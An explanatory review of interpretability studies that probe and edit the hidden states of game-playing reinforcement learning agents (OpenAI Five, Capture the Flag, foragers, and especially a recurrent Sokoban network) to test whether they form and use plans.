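If one tower will fall in 30 seconds and another in 90, the label is 0.78, the value for the nearer event, because the label is the maximum of the two values. For rewards such as gold, Raiman and colleagues sum the values instead, which gives the formula for a state value with gold in place of the agent's full reward.

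A prediction combines how likely an event is with how soon it will happen. An output of 0.37 could mean that a tower will certainly fall in two minutes, or that it has a 37% chance of falling immediately. Berner and colleagues therefore warn against reading the building predictions as calibrated probabilities.

### Why the decoder learns from its own estimates

The machines that play the training games send off their data in slices of 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play. If they waited for whole games to finish, the agent would train on data from an outdated version of itself. But a slice doesn't show whether a tower falls 60 seconds after the slice begins.

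The decoder fills the gap with its own prediction at the end of the slice, a technique called *bootstrapping*. Q-learning similarly uses its estimate for the next state in place of the rewards still to come. If the decoder outputs 0.70 at the boundary when the right prediction is 0.81, the label for the slice's first step is γ²⁵⁶ × 0.70, or about 0.53, instead of 0.61. Errors at the boundary carry over into the labels this way, but the labels for earlier slices improve as the decoder learns to predict events just after a boundary.

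Raiman and colleagues considered labelling saved games instead, which would have avoided bootstrapping. They rejected the idea because the decoders might generalise poorly and might not capture how the agent revises its plans.

### What the decoders predicted

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 games that the agent played against itself, after using 4,000 other games to choose the threshold for a positive prediction. Predictions of team objectives were best at around version 10,000 of the agent, while predictions of enemy objectives kept improving until the last version, 56,000. The F1 scores they plot lie between roughly 0.6 and 0.85.

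To measure how far ahead the decoders could predict events, the researchers recorded the earliest correct prediction of each one. They conclude that the agent plans objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead. This measure is generous because only the first correct prediction counts, and a decoder with fluctuating output will sometimes cross the threshold early by luck.

The researchers also applied the decoders to the two games in which OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champions. In the first game, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later OpenAI Five was about to carry it out. In the second, they predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy base until an enemy hero arrived to defend it.

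### What a missing baseline leaves open

Neither paper reports a decoder trained on the raw observation. Each hero receives about 16,000 values per step, including the positions of visible units and the remaining health of buildings over the last 16 steps. A multilayer network could learn from these values that a badly damaged tower with three attackers beside it will soon fall.

The hidden state may therefore contain a forecast or an intention to attack, or it may contain only facts about the present from which the decoder predicts later events. A good baseline would need memory, since the current observation leaves out much of what the agent has seen. If such a baseline predicted buildings' destruction as well and as early as the decoders did, the results would be evidence only that the hidden state contains facts about the present.

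Raiman and colleagues compare the hidden states of version 56,000 with those of version 0, from the start of training, which is close to an untrained baseline. They found that events could be predicted earlier from version 56,000's hidden states. They don't specify whether every version was tested on the same games. If each version played its own games, the comparison also reflects how predictable each version's play was.

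Some details fit the idea that the hidden state reflects intentions. The five heroes receive nearly identical observations, but Berner and colleagues found that their decoders sometimes gave different predictions about who would join an attack. In the replay, the heroes predicted to stay away were busy elsewhere on the map. But a decoder could also predict who would join from a hero's position. Nobody edited the hidden state to see whether a hero would change its target, so the experiments don't show that the agent uses the information the decoders extract.

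### The team's plans and the enemy's

A forecast of the agent's own objective is partly a forecast of its behaviour. If a hero always attacked the nearest tower, its next target would be easy to predict even if its network held no information about what happens when a tower falls. An enemy objective depends on opponents whom the network does not control and often cannot see. Predicting it requires the hidden state to hold information about where those opponents are, what they tend to do, or how well the team can defend. Successful forecasts of enemy objectives are therefore better evidence that the network holds information about the world.

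The different timing of the two curves fits this. The agent was still far from its full strength at version 10,000. Berner and colleagues give a skill rating of 210 at version 15,000 and 258 at version 54,000, on a scale where a lead of about 8 means winning 80% of games. Forecasts of the enemy's objectives kept improving, but forecasts of the agent's own objectives stopped improving well before the agent reached full strength, possibly because stronger opponents defend better, which makes it harder to tell whether an attack will succeed.

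The evidence from enemy objectives is also limited. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the agent or an earlier version of it, so it behaves much as the agent would. The agent's reward also subtracts whatever the other team earns, so anticipating the loss of a building helps to predict value. Finally, the labels never covered what would follow from a move that neither team makes, so the results show forecasts rather than transition knowledge.

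### Yes-or-no questions in Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) had already probed a recurrent agent for facts about the past, present and future. Their agents saw only first-person pixels and played Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena, where each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base.

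The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each at five times, from 20 frames before the current moment to 20 frames after it, which gave 200 variables. For each variable, they trained a linear classifier on the hidden state using 4.5 million game situations. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing scores 50%. The classifier for whether both flags had been dropped away from their bases scored 91%, compared with 70% for a simpler agent trained by self-play.

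The agent's hidden state was especially informative about the past. Its forecasts reached at most 1.3 seconds ahead, or 20 frames at 15 actions per second. The agent's position and heading are usually enough to predict whether it will be in the enemy base by then. Jaderberg and colleagues probed an untrained network for comparison but report no probe on the pixels. Raiman and colleagues made the untrained comparison only in effect. The screen in Jaderberg and colleagues' game also displays the status of the flags, so some questions required little memory.

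They describe this knowledge as emerging purely from reinforcement learning. However, the agents had two extra training tasks, one of which was to predict rewards from recent observations. Each agent's slower recurrent layer also learned to predict how the faster layer's internal state would develop. These additions did not amount to an explicit model, but they shaped the hidden state along with reward.

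### Where a foraging agent will be

Simmons-Edler and colleagues looked much further ahead, relative to the pace of the game. Their foragers see 9 × 11 squares of a 96 × 96 arena and have a recurrent layer of 512 units. The researchers fitted a linear regression, with a penalty on large weights, to predict the agent's position at earlier and later steps from its current hidden state. They used the first 75% of each episode for fitting and the rest for testing. The regression beat a chance baseline, built from the average distance the agent moves, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future.

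Simmons-Edler and colleagues treat this as evidence of long-range planning, but the agent's present position could explain much of it. The agent starts in the centre of the arena. If it is now 40 squares to the left, it has only about 8 squares before the edge, so in 100 steps it will probably be further to the right. A regression given only the current position could therefore beat a baseline based on average movement. A fairer comparison would give the baseline the true current position.

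The agents in the main decoding experiment had extra training to predict their own position. Without it, decoding of both past and future positions fell to chance, yet oddly the agents' movement patterns changed little. They could apparently still explore and return to food without a representation of position that a linear regression could read.

The behavioural evidence for memory is stronger. In 7,978 choices between food patches, the agents favoured patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, which they eat. Agents without a recurrent layer often got stuck moving in small loops and died much sooner. These results show that the agents use information about the past to choose where to go, but not that they represent the route before taking it.

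### Predicting the next five actions

The missing comparison with the current state is the starting point of Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban:

- MuZero, which searches with a learned model.
- Thinker, which has a learned model and learns how to use it for planning.
- DRC, a model-free recurrent agent that does well at planning puzzles.
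- IMPALA, which is also model-free, here without its recurrent layer.

For each agent, two networks learned to predict the next five actions. A prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. The baseline network received the current board and action. The other also received the agent's internal computations, which for MuZero meant the line of play its search had visited most.

With 50,000 training examples, access to the plan raised prediction accuracy for MuZero from 40% to 87%. Access to the activations improved accuracy only moderately for DRC and IMPALA. Chung and colleagues classify IMPALA as an agent that does not plan, so better prediction is not by itself a sign of planning. They suggest that the activations may contain plans, or may simply describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from.

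IMPALA's activations can't have contained any information that the baseline lacked. The agent always took its most probable action, Sokoban has no randomness, and this version had no memory, so the current board determined all five moves. The activations could only make those moves easier to predict. DRC's choices also depend on its hidden state, so its activations could hold information that the current board does not.

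In a second task, the researchers tried to predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen empty square within five moves. They painted the square blue, which had no effect on the game. The activations of DRC and IMPALA gave no advantage, probably because the agents had learned to ignore a colour that didn't affect reward. Adding IMPALA's earlier layers helped slightly, which suggests that information about the colour fades in later layers. MuZero's plans did help, but the researchers had trained its model to reproduce the whole board, including details irrelevant to reward.

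Chung and colleagues also made predictions about the model-free agents by training a separate model of Sokoban and running the agent inside it for five steps. When that model was accurate, these predictions were better than those from MuZero's plans. When they made it inaccurate, for example by shrinking it, predictions of actions generally lost more accuracy than those based on the plans. The accurate forecasts combined the agent's policy with the separate model's knowledge of Sokoban's transitions, so they are not evidence that DRC or IMPALA had such knowledge. To find out whether DRC's activations contain a plan, researchers have to look for it there, for example by probing for the paths along which the agent will push the boxes.

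## Plans decoded from Sokoban agents

The prediction experiment by Chung and colleagues did not settle whether DRC, a model-free Sokoban agent, holds plans. Two studies looked for plans directly in the activations of agents with this design, and both found them. The studies reach different conclusions about whether the agent finds its plans by search.

### A puzzle with irreversible moves

A Sokoban agent can push a box one square if the square beyond it is free, but it can't pull a box or push two at once. A box in a corner therefore stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the level can't be solved. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, and no fast general method for solving it is known.

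Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, gave their agent 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for finishing the level and −0.01 for every step. With these rewards, an agent that takes the quickest points can make a level impossible to finish. Suppose a target lies at the mouth of a corridor with a box right beside it, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns 1 point immediately but blocks the corridor, which forfeits the 11 points for placing the last box and finishing. The agent has to push the near box out of the way first, which earns no immediate reward.

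A program generates the levels at random and researchers test the agent on new ones, so memorising solutions doesn't help. Guez and colleagues produced 900,000 training levels and two harder sets. The *medium* set contains levels that a smaller network failed to solve in ten attempts, and the *hard* set contains 3,332 levels that a stronger network failed to solve in ten.

### A recurrent network in the shape of the board

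DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. An ordinary LSTM layer keeps its memory as one long list of numbers, while a ConvLSTM keeps a grid with 32 numbers for each square of the board. It updates each square from the 3 × 3 patch around it, using the same weights everywhere. Each layer has two such grids, a *cell state* that serves as its longer-term memory and an output that it passes on.

The agent in most of the experiments has three of these layers and runs the whole stack three times before each move. Each run is a *tick*. If i is the encoded image of the board, s is everything the layers carry from one move to the next, and f is one tick, then

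s_t = f( f( f( s_{t−1}, i_t ), i_t ), i_t )

A 3 × 3 filter moves information by one square, so the nine layer updates in a move can carry it about nine squares, which may be less than the length of a winding route. The network also feeds averages and maxima over the whole board back to every square, which spreads information faster but discards its location. After the last tick, a small fully connected network turns the activations into a policy and a value.

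Guez and colleagues trained DRC with IMPALA's actor-critic method. No part of the network is designed to predict the next board or to search, although its grid-shaped hidden state suits a puzzle in which each push affects only neighbouring squares.

### Behaviour that resembles planning

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They argued that a planning agent should cope with new situations, learn from little data and do better when it has more time to compute.

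DRC solved 99% of unseen levels of ordinary difficulty after a billion training steps. A large network without recurrence solved 96%, an agent with an explicit learned model 84%, and an agent with ordinary LSTM layers 74%. When trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels. For a version with one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points. DRC lost only 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven boxes, although it trained on levels with four.

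To test the effect of extra computing time, the researchers forced the agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. During these *thinking steps*, the board doesn't change, but the network keeps computing. DRC solved about 5% more medium levels, while the agent with ordinary LSTM layers gained nothing. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of DRC and measured a net gain of 4.7% with six thinking steps, as the agent newly solved 6.9% of the levels and newly failed 2.2%.

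This gain suggests that the network computes something over time, but its behaviour doesn't show what. Any recurrent network whose activations need several ticks to settle might improve in the same way. Bush and colleagues therefore asked whether DRC plans or has only learned complicated rules of thumb that look like planning.

### Two labels for every square

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The definition doesn't require an explicit model, as long as the agent predicts the consequences somehow.

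The researchers guessed that an agent with a grid-shaped memory would store its plan as information about each square, so they gave every square two labels. *Box push direction* is the direction in which a box will next be pushed off the square, and *agent approach direction* is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Each label is one of four directions or "never". They paired the box leaving with the agent arriving because the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square. The probes did somewhat worse with the reverse pair, the direction in which the agent leaves and the direction from which a box arrives.

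The table gives macro F1 scores for probes that read one square or a 3 × 3 patch of the second layer's cell state, alongside the same kinds of probe on the raw board:

| Label | Probe reads | Weights, on activations | F1, layer 2 | F1, raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box push direction | One square | 160 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction | 3 × 3 squares | 1,440 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Agent approach direction | One square | 160 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
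| Agent approach direction | 3 × 3 squares | 1,440 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

The network seems to store each part of its plan at the square it concerns, because probes on the activations improve little when given the larger patch. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of its next moves in order. They trained probes with 10,240 weights on a whole layer at once to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. DRC's plan is apparently more like a map with arrows on it than a list of instructions. The map doesn't specify which box to push first, so the plan isn't quite complete.

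The labels come from what the agent later does, so a good score alone shows only that its behaviour can be predicted. The case that the arrows represent a plan depends on how they form and on what happens when someone changes them.

### How the arrows form

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over the first few ticks, some forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once. The researchers compare this to bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem until the two searches meet.

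Some routes also changed. In one level, the arrows first led a box down through a corridor to the nearest target. A box in that corridor would have cut the agent off from another box, and over the following ticks the arrows switched to a longer route around it. In other levels, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the arrows changed to go around it. When they opened a shortcut by removing a wall, the arrows changed in only some levels. Arrows also appeared on boards with no agent, although in some cases they later vanished.

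These examples come from levels that the researchers built by hand to make the plans easy to see, so they don't show how often routes change in ordinary play. In a more systematic test, the agent had to stand still for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' F1 scores for both labels rose over those ticks, so the arrows came closer to what the agent would later do, even though the board had not changed.

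Bush and colleagues also built levels around the corridor trap, 80 for each of four corridor lengths. If information about the far box has to spread back to the corridor's mouth, levels with longer corridors should take longer to solve. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved half or more of the levels without any extra time. To reach the same success rate, it needed one thinking step at length 6, two at length 10 and three at length 14. In the longest corridors, the decoded arrows first showed the agent pushing the near box onto its target. A path then grew back from the far end, and once it reached the mouth, the arrows changed to show the agent pushing the near box aside.

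During training, the agent's plans became easier to decode as it came to benefit more from thinking time. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels it could solve only with five thinking steps. The correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, since a network improves in many ways early in training, but it does rule out an agent that benefits from thinking time long before it has a plan to refine.

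### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the agent uses the arrows, Bush and colleagues edited its cell state. For a chosen square and label k, they added the probe's weights for that label to the square's 32 activations:

g′ = g + wₖ

They did this in two types of hand-built levels, with 200 levels of each type. In *Agent-Shortcut* levels, all the boxes and targets are in one area, which the agent can reach by a short route or a long one. In *Box-Shortcut* levels, three boxes are next to targets and the fourth can travel by a short route or a long one. Without the edit, the agent chooses the short route. The researchers added the weights for "never" to every square on the short route at each step. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route until the agent started along it. The edit counted as a success only if the agent solved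 the level by the long route.

| Edited layer | Agent takes the long path | Same, random vectors | Box takes the long route | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random vectors varied a lot from one set to another, and in five of the six settings these vectors sent the agent or box the long way about 30% of the time. In a level with only two routes, disturbing the activations along one of them may be enough to make the agent take the other. The probes' weights still worked much better than random vectors, though the difference was less clear for boxes in the first layer.

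Another experiment is harder to explain as mere disturbance, because random damage should rarely help an agent solve levels it otherwise fails. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels with the corridor trap, none of which the agent could solve without thinking steps. They then edited the second layer to add a single arrow at the corridor's mouth, marking that the agent would later step into it. With this edit, the agent solved many levels it otherwise failed, the same effect as giving it extra time to think. Edits that marked the near box to be pushed aside worked much better in the third layer, and in the second they did no better than random vectors.

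### Harder levels and a more exact edit

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their DRC for about 2 billion steps, eight times as long, and tested it on the hard levels. Their probes used 192 activations per square, from both grids of all three layers. The probe for box directions reached an F1 of 86.4%, and the one for agent directions reached 72.3%. The box probe predicted more than 90% of box moves correctly 50 steps before they happened. The team left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming.

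Adding a probe's weights has a drawback, which is that the effect depends on where the activations started. Taufeeque and colleagues instead chose a target score α for the desired direction and looked for the smallest change to the activations that reaches it:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

Here h is the list of activations, p is the probe's list of weights for that direction, and ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If a square had two activations, 1 and 2, and the weights were 3 and 4, the score would be 3 + 8 = 11 and ‖p‖² would be 25. To reach a score of 61, the formula would add (61 − 11) / 25 = 2 times the weights, giving activations of 7 and 10 and a score of 21 + 40 = 61. If the score were already above 61, the formula would change nothing. Adding the weights once, as in the simpler method, always raises the score by 25. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of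 the other four labels to 0, so that the old direction doesn't interfere with the new one. They report that they needed this method to see any effects on the hard levels.

At each test they edited the current square of a box or of the agent and checked whether the next move followed the new direction:

| Probe | F1 | Average success | Best-case success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
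| Agent directions | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The average success rate covers every direction the researchers tried to impose, including many bad moves that the agent tended not to make, such as pushing a box against a wall it would later have to leave. For the best-case rate, they tried all three alternative directions for each box and counted a success if any of them worked without creating an obvious dead end. If a box has one sensible alternative and the edit works only for that one, the box counts as one success in three toward the average and as a full success toward the best case.

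These rates aren't directly comparable with those of Bush and colleagues, so the 49.3% is not a failed replication of the 80.6%. In the hand-built levels, an intervention succeeds if the agent finishes the whole level by a safe but slow route, after edits to many squares at every step. In the hard levels, it succeeds if editing one square changes one move, in a position where most changes may be disastrous. The networks, probes and edits also differed.

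The studies differ on which arrows matter more. In the hand-built levels, edits to the agent's path worked better than edits to the boxes' routes, but in the hard levels the agent probe had little effect. This is probably because, in ordinary levels, where the agent has to stand to push the boxes determines its path. In Agent-Shortcut levels, both paths lead to the same boxes, so the box routes don't determine which one the agent takes. Taufeeque and colleagues saw this in a small level of their own, with one box beside its target and two equally good paths. Editing the agent's arrows decided which path it took. They conclude that the network relies on box directions first and agent directions second.

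The agent also usually worked out a better plan and followed it once the researchers stopped editing. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that editing a single square leaves the rest of the board's activations in conflict with the new direction, which might explain both this recovery and why the agent would not make bad pushes.

The researchers also tested whether the grid layers can plan on boards larger than the 10 × 10 training boards (outer wall included). The network's final layers accept only that size, so the researchers replaced them with probes that read the next move from the third layer. With no further training, the modified network solved 64 of 484 levels larger than 10 squares in both directions. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area of the training levels.

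### Pacing

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which they call *pacing*. Each move loses the agent 0.1 points in their version of the game, but they propose that training favours pacing because it gives the network more ticks before an irreversible push.

The researchers recorded 13,702 pacing cycles in medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps. In hard levels, the box probe's F1 was 51% when a cycle began, against 68% at the same point in episodes without a cycle, so the agent tended to pace when its plan was still poor. The F1 rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced each cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at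 least 60% of levels.

They also retrained the network with an added do-nothing action that carried a smaller penalty than a move. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agent used this action, while the total number of steps spent in cycles or standing still stayed about the same. This is what one would expect if the agent paces mostly to gain time and less often by accident.

Pacing in cycles helps to explain why forced thinking steps work. In levels that the agent could solve only with six thinking steps, it otherwise placed its first box on a target about four steps too early. The agent delays some pushes on its own, but not always for long enough. However, a probe for whether the agent was in a cycle had an F1 of only 31%, against 13% for always answering yes. The network seems to delay when its plan is unfinished, but without clearly representing that it is doing so.

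### The disagreement over search

Both groups agree that DRC holds a plan and that the plan affects its moves, but they disagree about how the network forms that plan. Bush and colleagues describe the process as a search that evaluates routes and revises them. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with what they call low confidence, that the network does not search.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Taufeeque and colleagues use *plan* for a sequence of future actions and reserve *search* for a process that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. Bush and colleagues require only that the agent evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. A network that forms one route, reaches a point where it fails, and overwrites it with another would meet Bush and colleagues' requirement but would not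 count as search for Taufeeque and colleagues, because it never compared two rival plans.

Taufeeque and colleagues saw plans change over time. In one level, the arrows for a box first pointed down and right, but the agent later took it another way. They found no sign of rival plans present at the same moment, and no sign in their probes of a separate value for each plan. They also compared DRC with A*, a standard search algorithm that finds the shortest solution. If DRC searched similarly, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A* examines more positions, but the two numbers were hardly related. They note that DRC might still search by a different rule, and that the rest of their evidence is compatible with search.

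The revised routes in the hand-built levels don't settle whether the agent looks ahead. In some of these levels, the first route failed because the agent could not get underneath a box to push it up. A network could detect this from the squares around the box and erase the arrow without predicting anything further ahead. The corridor levels are harder to explain this way, because the reason to change the first push is up to 14 squares away. Even there, a path that grows backward until it meets a conflicting arrow may be enough to explain the change.

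A rare failure suggests that the agent follows rules of thumb. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues watched it push a box onto a target, replace it with a second box, and repeat this indefinitely. In other levels, Bush and colleagues had seen this kind of conflict resolved in the arrows. An agent that compared the outcomes of complete plans should not get stuck in such a loop, but one that repairs its plan piece by piece could. To settle which kind of agent this is, researchers would need to find two routes for the same box in the activations at once, and the mechanism that selects between them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) takes a step in this direction by tracing the plan in the network of Taufeeque and colleagues to individual channels and weights.

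### Networks without recurrence, and another game

The grid-shaped memory and the repeated ticks might be necessary for plans to form, so both groups also examined simpler networks. Bush and colleagues first trained a DRC with nine layers and a single tick, which is close to an ordinary recurrent network. It solved 94.2% of unseen levels of ordinary difficulty, and five thinking steps let it solve 5.3% more medium levels. Probes detected both kinds of arrow only in some of its later layers.

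They then trained a network without recurrence, made of 24 blocks that each apply filters and add the result to their input. Box directions became easier to decode until about the 10th block, and agent directions until about the 16th, so the network may settle the boxes' routes before working out its own path. Adding the probes' weights, multiplied by four, also steered this agent, most successfully in the first block. In two of the four levels drawn, the arrows formed a working plan by the 10th block.

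Taufeeque and colleagues found similar results in a network without recurrence. A probe on all its layers reached an F1 of 84.5% and predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. The plan didn't improve during an episode, because the network recomputes it from the board at every move. The network also solved fewer medium levels than DRC, 59% against 77%. Like any network without memory, it can't store information that isn't on the board, but the probes show that it works out a route from the board.

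These results complicate the comparison by Chung and colleagues, who counted a network without recurrence as an agent that doesn't plan. Judging by the arrows, such a network does seem to form plans, but they are worse than DRC's, and it can't improve them by waiting.

Plans may still be unusually easy to decode in Sokoban, since its boxes and targets are obvious places for a route to start and end. Bush and colleagues therefore trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, where ghosts chase the agent as it eats food in a 13 × 13 maze. Probes could hardly read the label that worked in Sokoban, the direction from which the agent will next enter each square. After some experimenting, Bush and colleagues found that probes could read a version limited to the next 16 steps, though with fairly low scores. The decoded squares tended to form connected paths, often towards a power pill or a ghost that the agent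 could eat, and large parts of these paths changed during play. They call these results very preliminary, and they ran no interventions on this agent. They suspect that their labels only correlate with whatever the agent uses to plan, because it seems to aim for nearby goals at varying distances instead of planning a fixed number of steps ahead.

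## How the Sokoban network builds its plan

Probing showed that DRC holds a plan and acts on it, but did not show how its weights produce the plan. In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues tried to find out by tracing the computation through the weights of the same trained network their group had probed a year earlier. The final version appeared at ICLR in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

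### Channels that hold a direction

Each of DRC's three layers outputs 32 numbers for every square of the board. One of these numbers taken across all the squares forms a map of the board called a *channel*, and the network has 96 channels. The researchers looked at every channel during play, guessed what it stood for, and tested the guess. Many channels track movement in one direction. In a "box down" channel, for example, a strong activation on a square means the agent will push a box down from that square. The researchers call a channel that holds planned movements a *path channel*.

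| Group | Channels | What the activation on a square stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave the square |
| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the agent will leave the square |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more of these directions |
| Next action, local | 4 | The agent's next move, marked on its own square |
| Next action, pooled | 4 | The agent's next move, copied to every square |
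| Entities | 8 | Mainly targets, with some boxes and the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. The earlier probes needed a learned weighted sum of many activations for each square, whereas a path channel gives the direction in a single number. The only adjustments needed are for sign, because some channels use negative numbers for "yes", and for position, because many maps are offset by a square or two.

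The path channels describe later moves much better than they describe the current board. When Taufeeque and colleagues predicted the box-movement channels from the positions of the agent, boxes, targets and floor, the average correlation was 21%. Adding the agent's later moves raised it to 66%.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others reach up to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. Suppose the agent will push one box right from a square and later push another box down from it. The short-term "right" channel is active on the square first, while a long-term channel stores "down". After the first push, "down" moves into a short-term channel.

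### Wiping and editing the channels

To test whether the plan depends on these channels, the researchers wiped what selected channels had stored over earlier steps. They replaced it with the values the network computes from the previous board alone, starting with an empty memory. Wiping the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while wiping the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Part of that difference could come from there being more path channels, so they also wiped 37 random path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The network therefore stores its plan mostly in the path channels, although the others matter too.

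In 10,000 positions, they also edited channels to make the agent choose a different move. They counted an edit as a success if it could produce at least one alternative move, the same criterion used for the best-case rate in the earlier probing study.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Both | 88.1% |
| Next action, local | 98.9% |
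| Next action, pooled | 99.7% |
| Earlier probe for box directions | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for agent directions | 20.7% |

The two near-perfect scores are the least informative, because the next-action channels come just before the output and have to determine the move. The box channels beat the earlier box probe by less than four percentage points, and each figure has a margin of error of more than two points. The gain for the agent's own path is much clearer. The researchers think the probes gave some weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, so editing along the probes' weights also disturbed channels that don't affect the move.

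### A corridor, tick by tick

The network builds its paths with *kernels*, the 3 × 3 grids of weights that update each square from the patch around it. The kernels that connect path channels to each other, which the researchers call *plan-extension kernels*, extend a path by one square. Forward kernels continue a path in the direction of travel, and backward kernels add the step before its start.

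A corridor of five squares, numbered from left to right, shows how this works. A box is on square 1, a target is on square 5, and the agent is to the left of the box. This example uses only the "box right" channel, with made-up weights. At each tick, a square's new value is its left neighbour's value plus twice its right neighbour's value, limited to between −1 and 1. The forward kernel contributes the left neighbour's part, and the backward kernel contributes the right neighbour's. The first layers, which process the image of the board, also add 1 on square 1, because a box is there, and on square 4, because pushing a box right from there puts it on the target.

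- At tick 1, squares 1 and 4 have the value 1 and the others have 0.
- At tick 2, the forward kernel fills square 2 and the backward kernel fills square 3. The path now runs from the box to the target. It does not continue into square 5, because the target cancels the extension.

Now replace the target on square 5 with a wall and put a target somewhere below the box instead. Only square 1 now gets the extra 1. When the path reaches the wall, the wall square turns negative and stays negative:

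| Tick | Square 1 (box) | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 (wall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 8 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At tick 6, square 4 receives 1 from its left and 2 × (−1) from its right, so it drops to −1. The backward kernel that builds paths from targets also erases a path from its blocked end. The real network is faster because it runs three layers at every tick, so a path can grow by a few squares per tick.

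Taufeeque and colleagues observed this on a 20 × 20 level. The network was building a path backward from the target and continued straight at a junction. It favours straight lines because the kernels that continue a path in the same direction have much larger weights than those that add a turn. The path met a wall, turned, and then met a second wall. Negative values spread back from the second wall to the junction, and the other branch became active and joined the path from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the plan went through the wall. This links the negative values to the change of route, though the test covered only one level.

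*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a simpler precursor of this idea, a recurrent network that learned from labelled examples to mark the path through a maze. In its output, negative values seem to start at dead ends and spread back to the nearest junction. Those mazes have only one path between any two points, so the network never has to choose between valid paths.

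### Two routes for one box

Sokoban often offers more than one route for a box. The earlier disagreement over whether DRC searches was partly about whether it ever represents two routes for the same box at once, and the researchers found that it does. In one level, a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were visible at the first tick, with similar activations on the box's square. By the second tick of the next step, only "down" remained on that square.

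The network chooses between routes through the kernels that connect its short-term channels. Each direction strengthens itself and weakens the others on the same square. For example, if "right" starts at 1 and "down" at 0.8, and each loses half of the other's value at every update, the values are 0.6 and 0.3 after one update and 0.45 and 0 after two. The positive connection from "right" to itself then builds it back up. In the blocked corridor, "right" falls to −1 on the box's square, and subtracting half of a negative number raises "down". The researchers call this mechanism *winner-takes-all*. When they set the kernels between "down" and "right" to zero, both routes stayed active. Long-term channels don't take part in this competition, so a move planned for later can remain there.

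Taufeeque and colleagues had concluded with low confidence that DRC does not search. After this analysis, they agree with Bush and colleagues, who had described the process as parallel bidirectional planning, although the conference version calls it only "planning-like". Choosing between two routes by the strength of their activations is closer to search than repairing a single route, but that strength is a crude measure of how good a route is. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, yet longer routes do not have weaker activations. A short route usually wins because it connects the box to the target first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues accordingly call the activations "sort of a value function".

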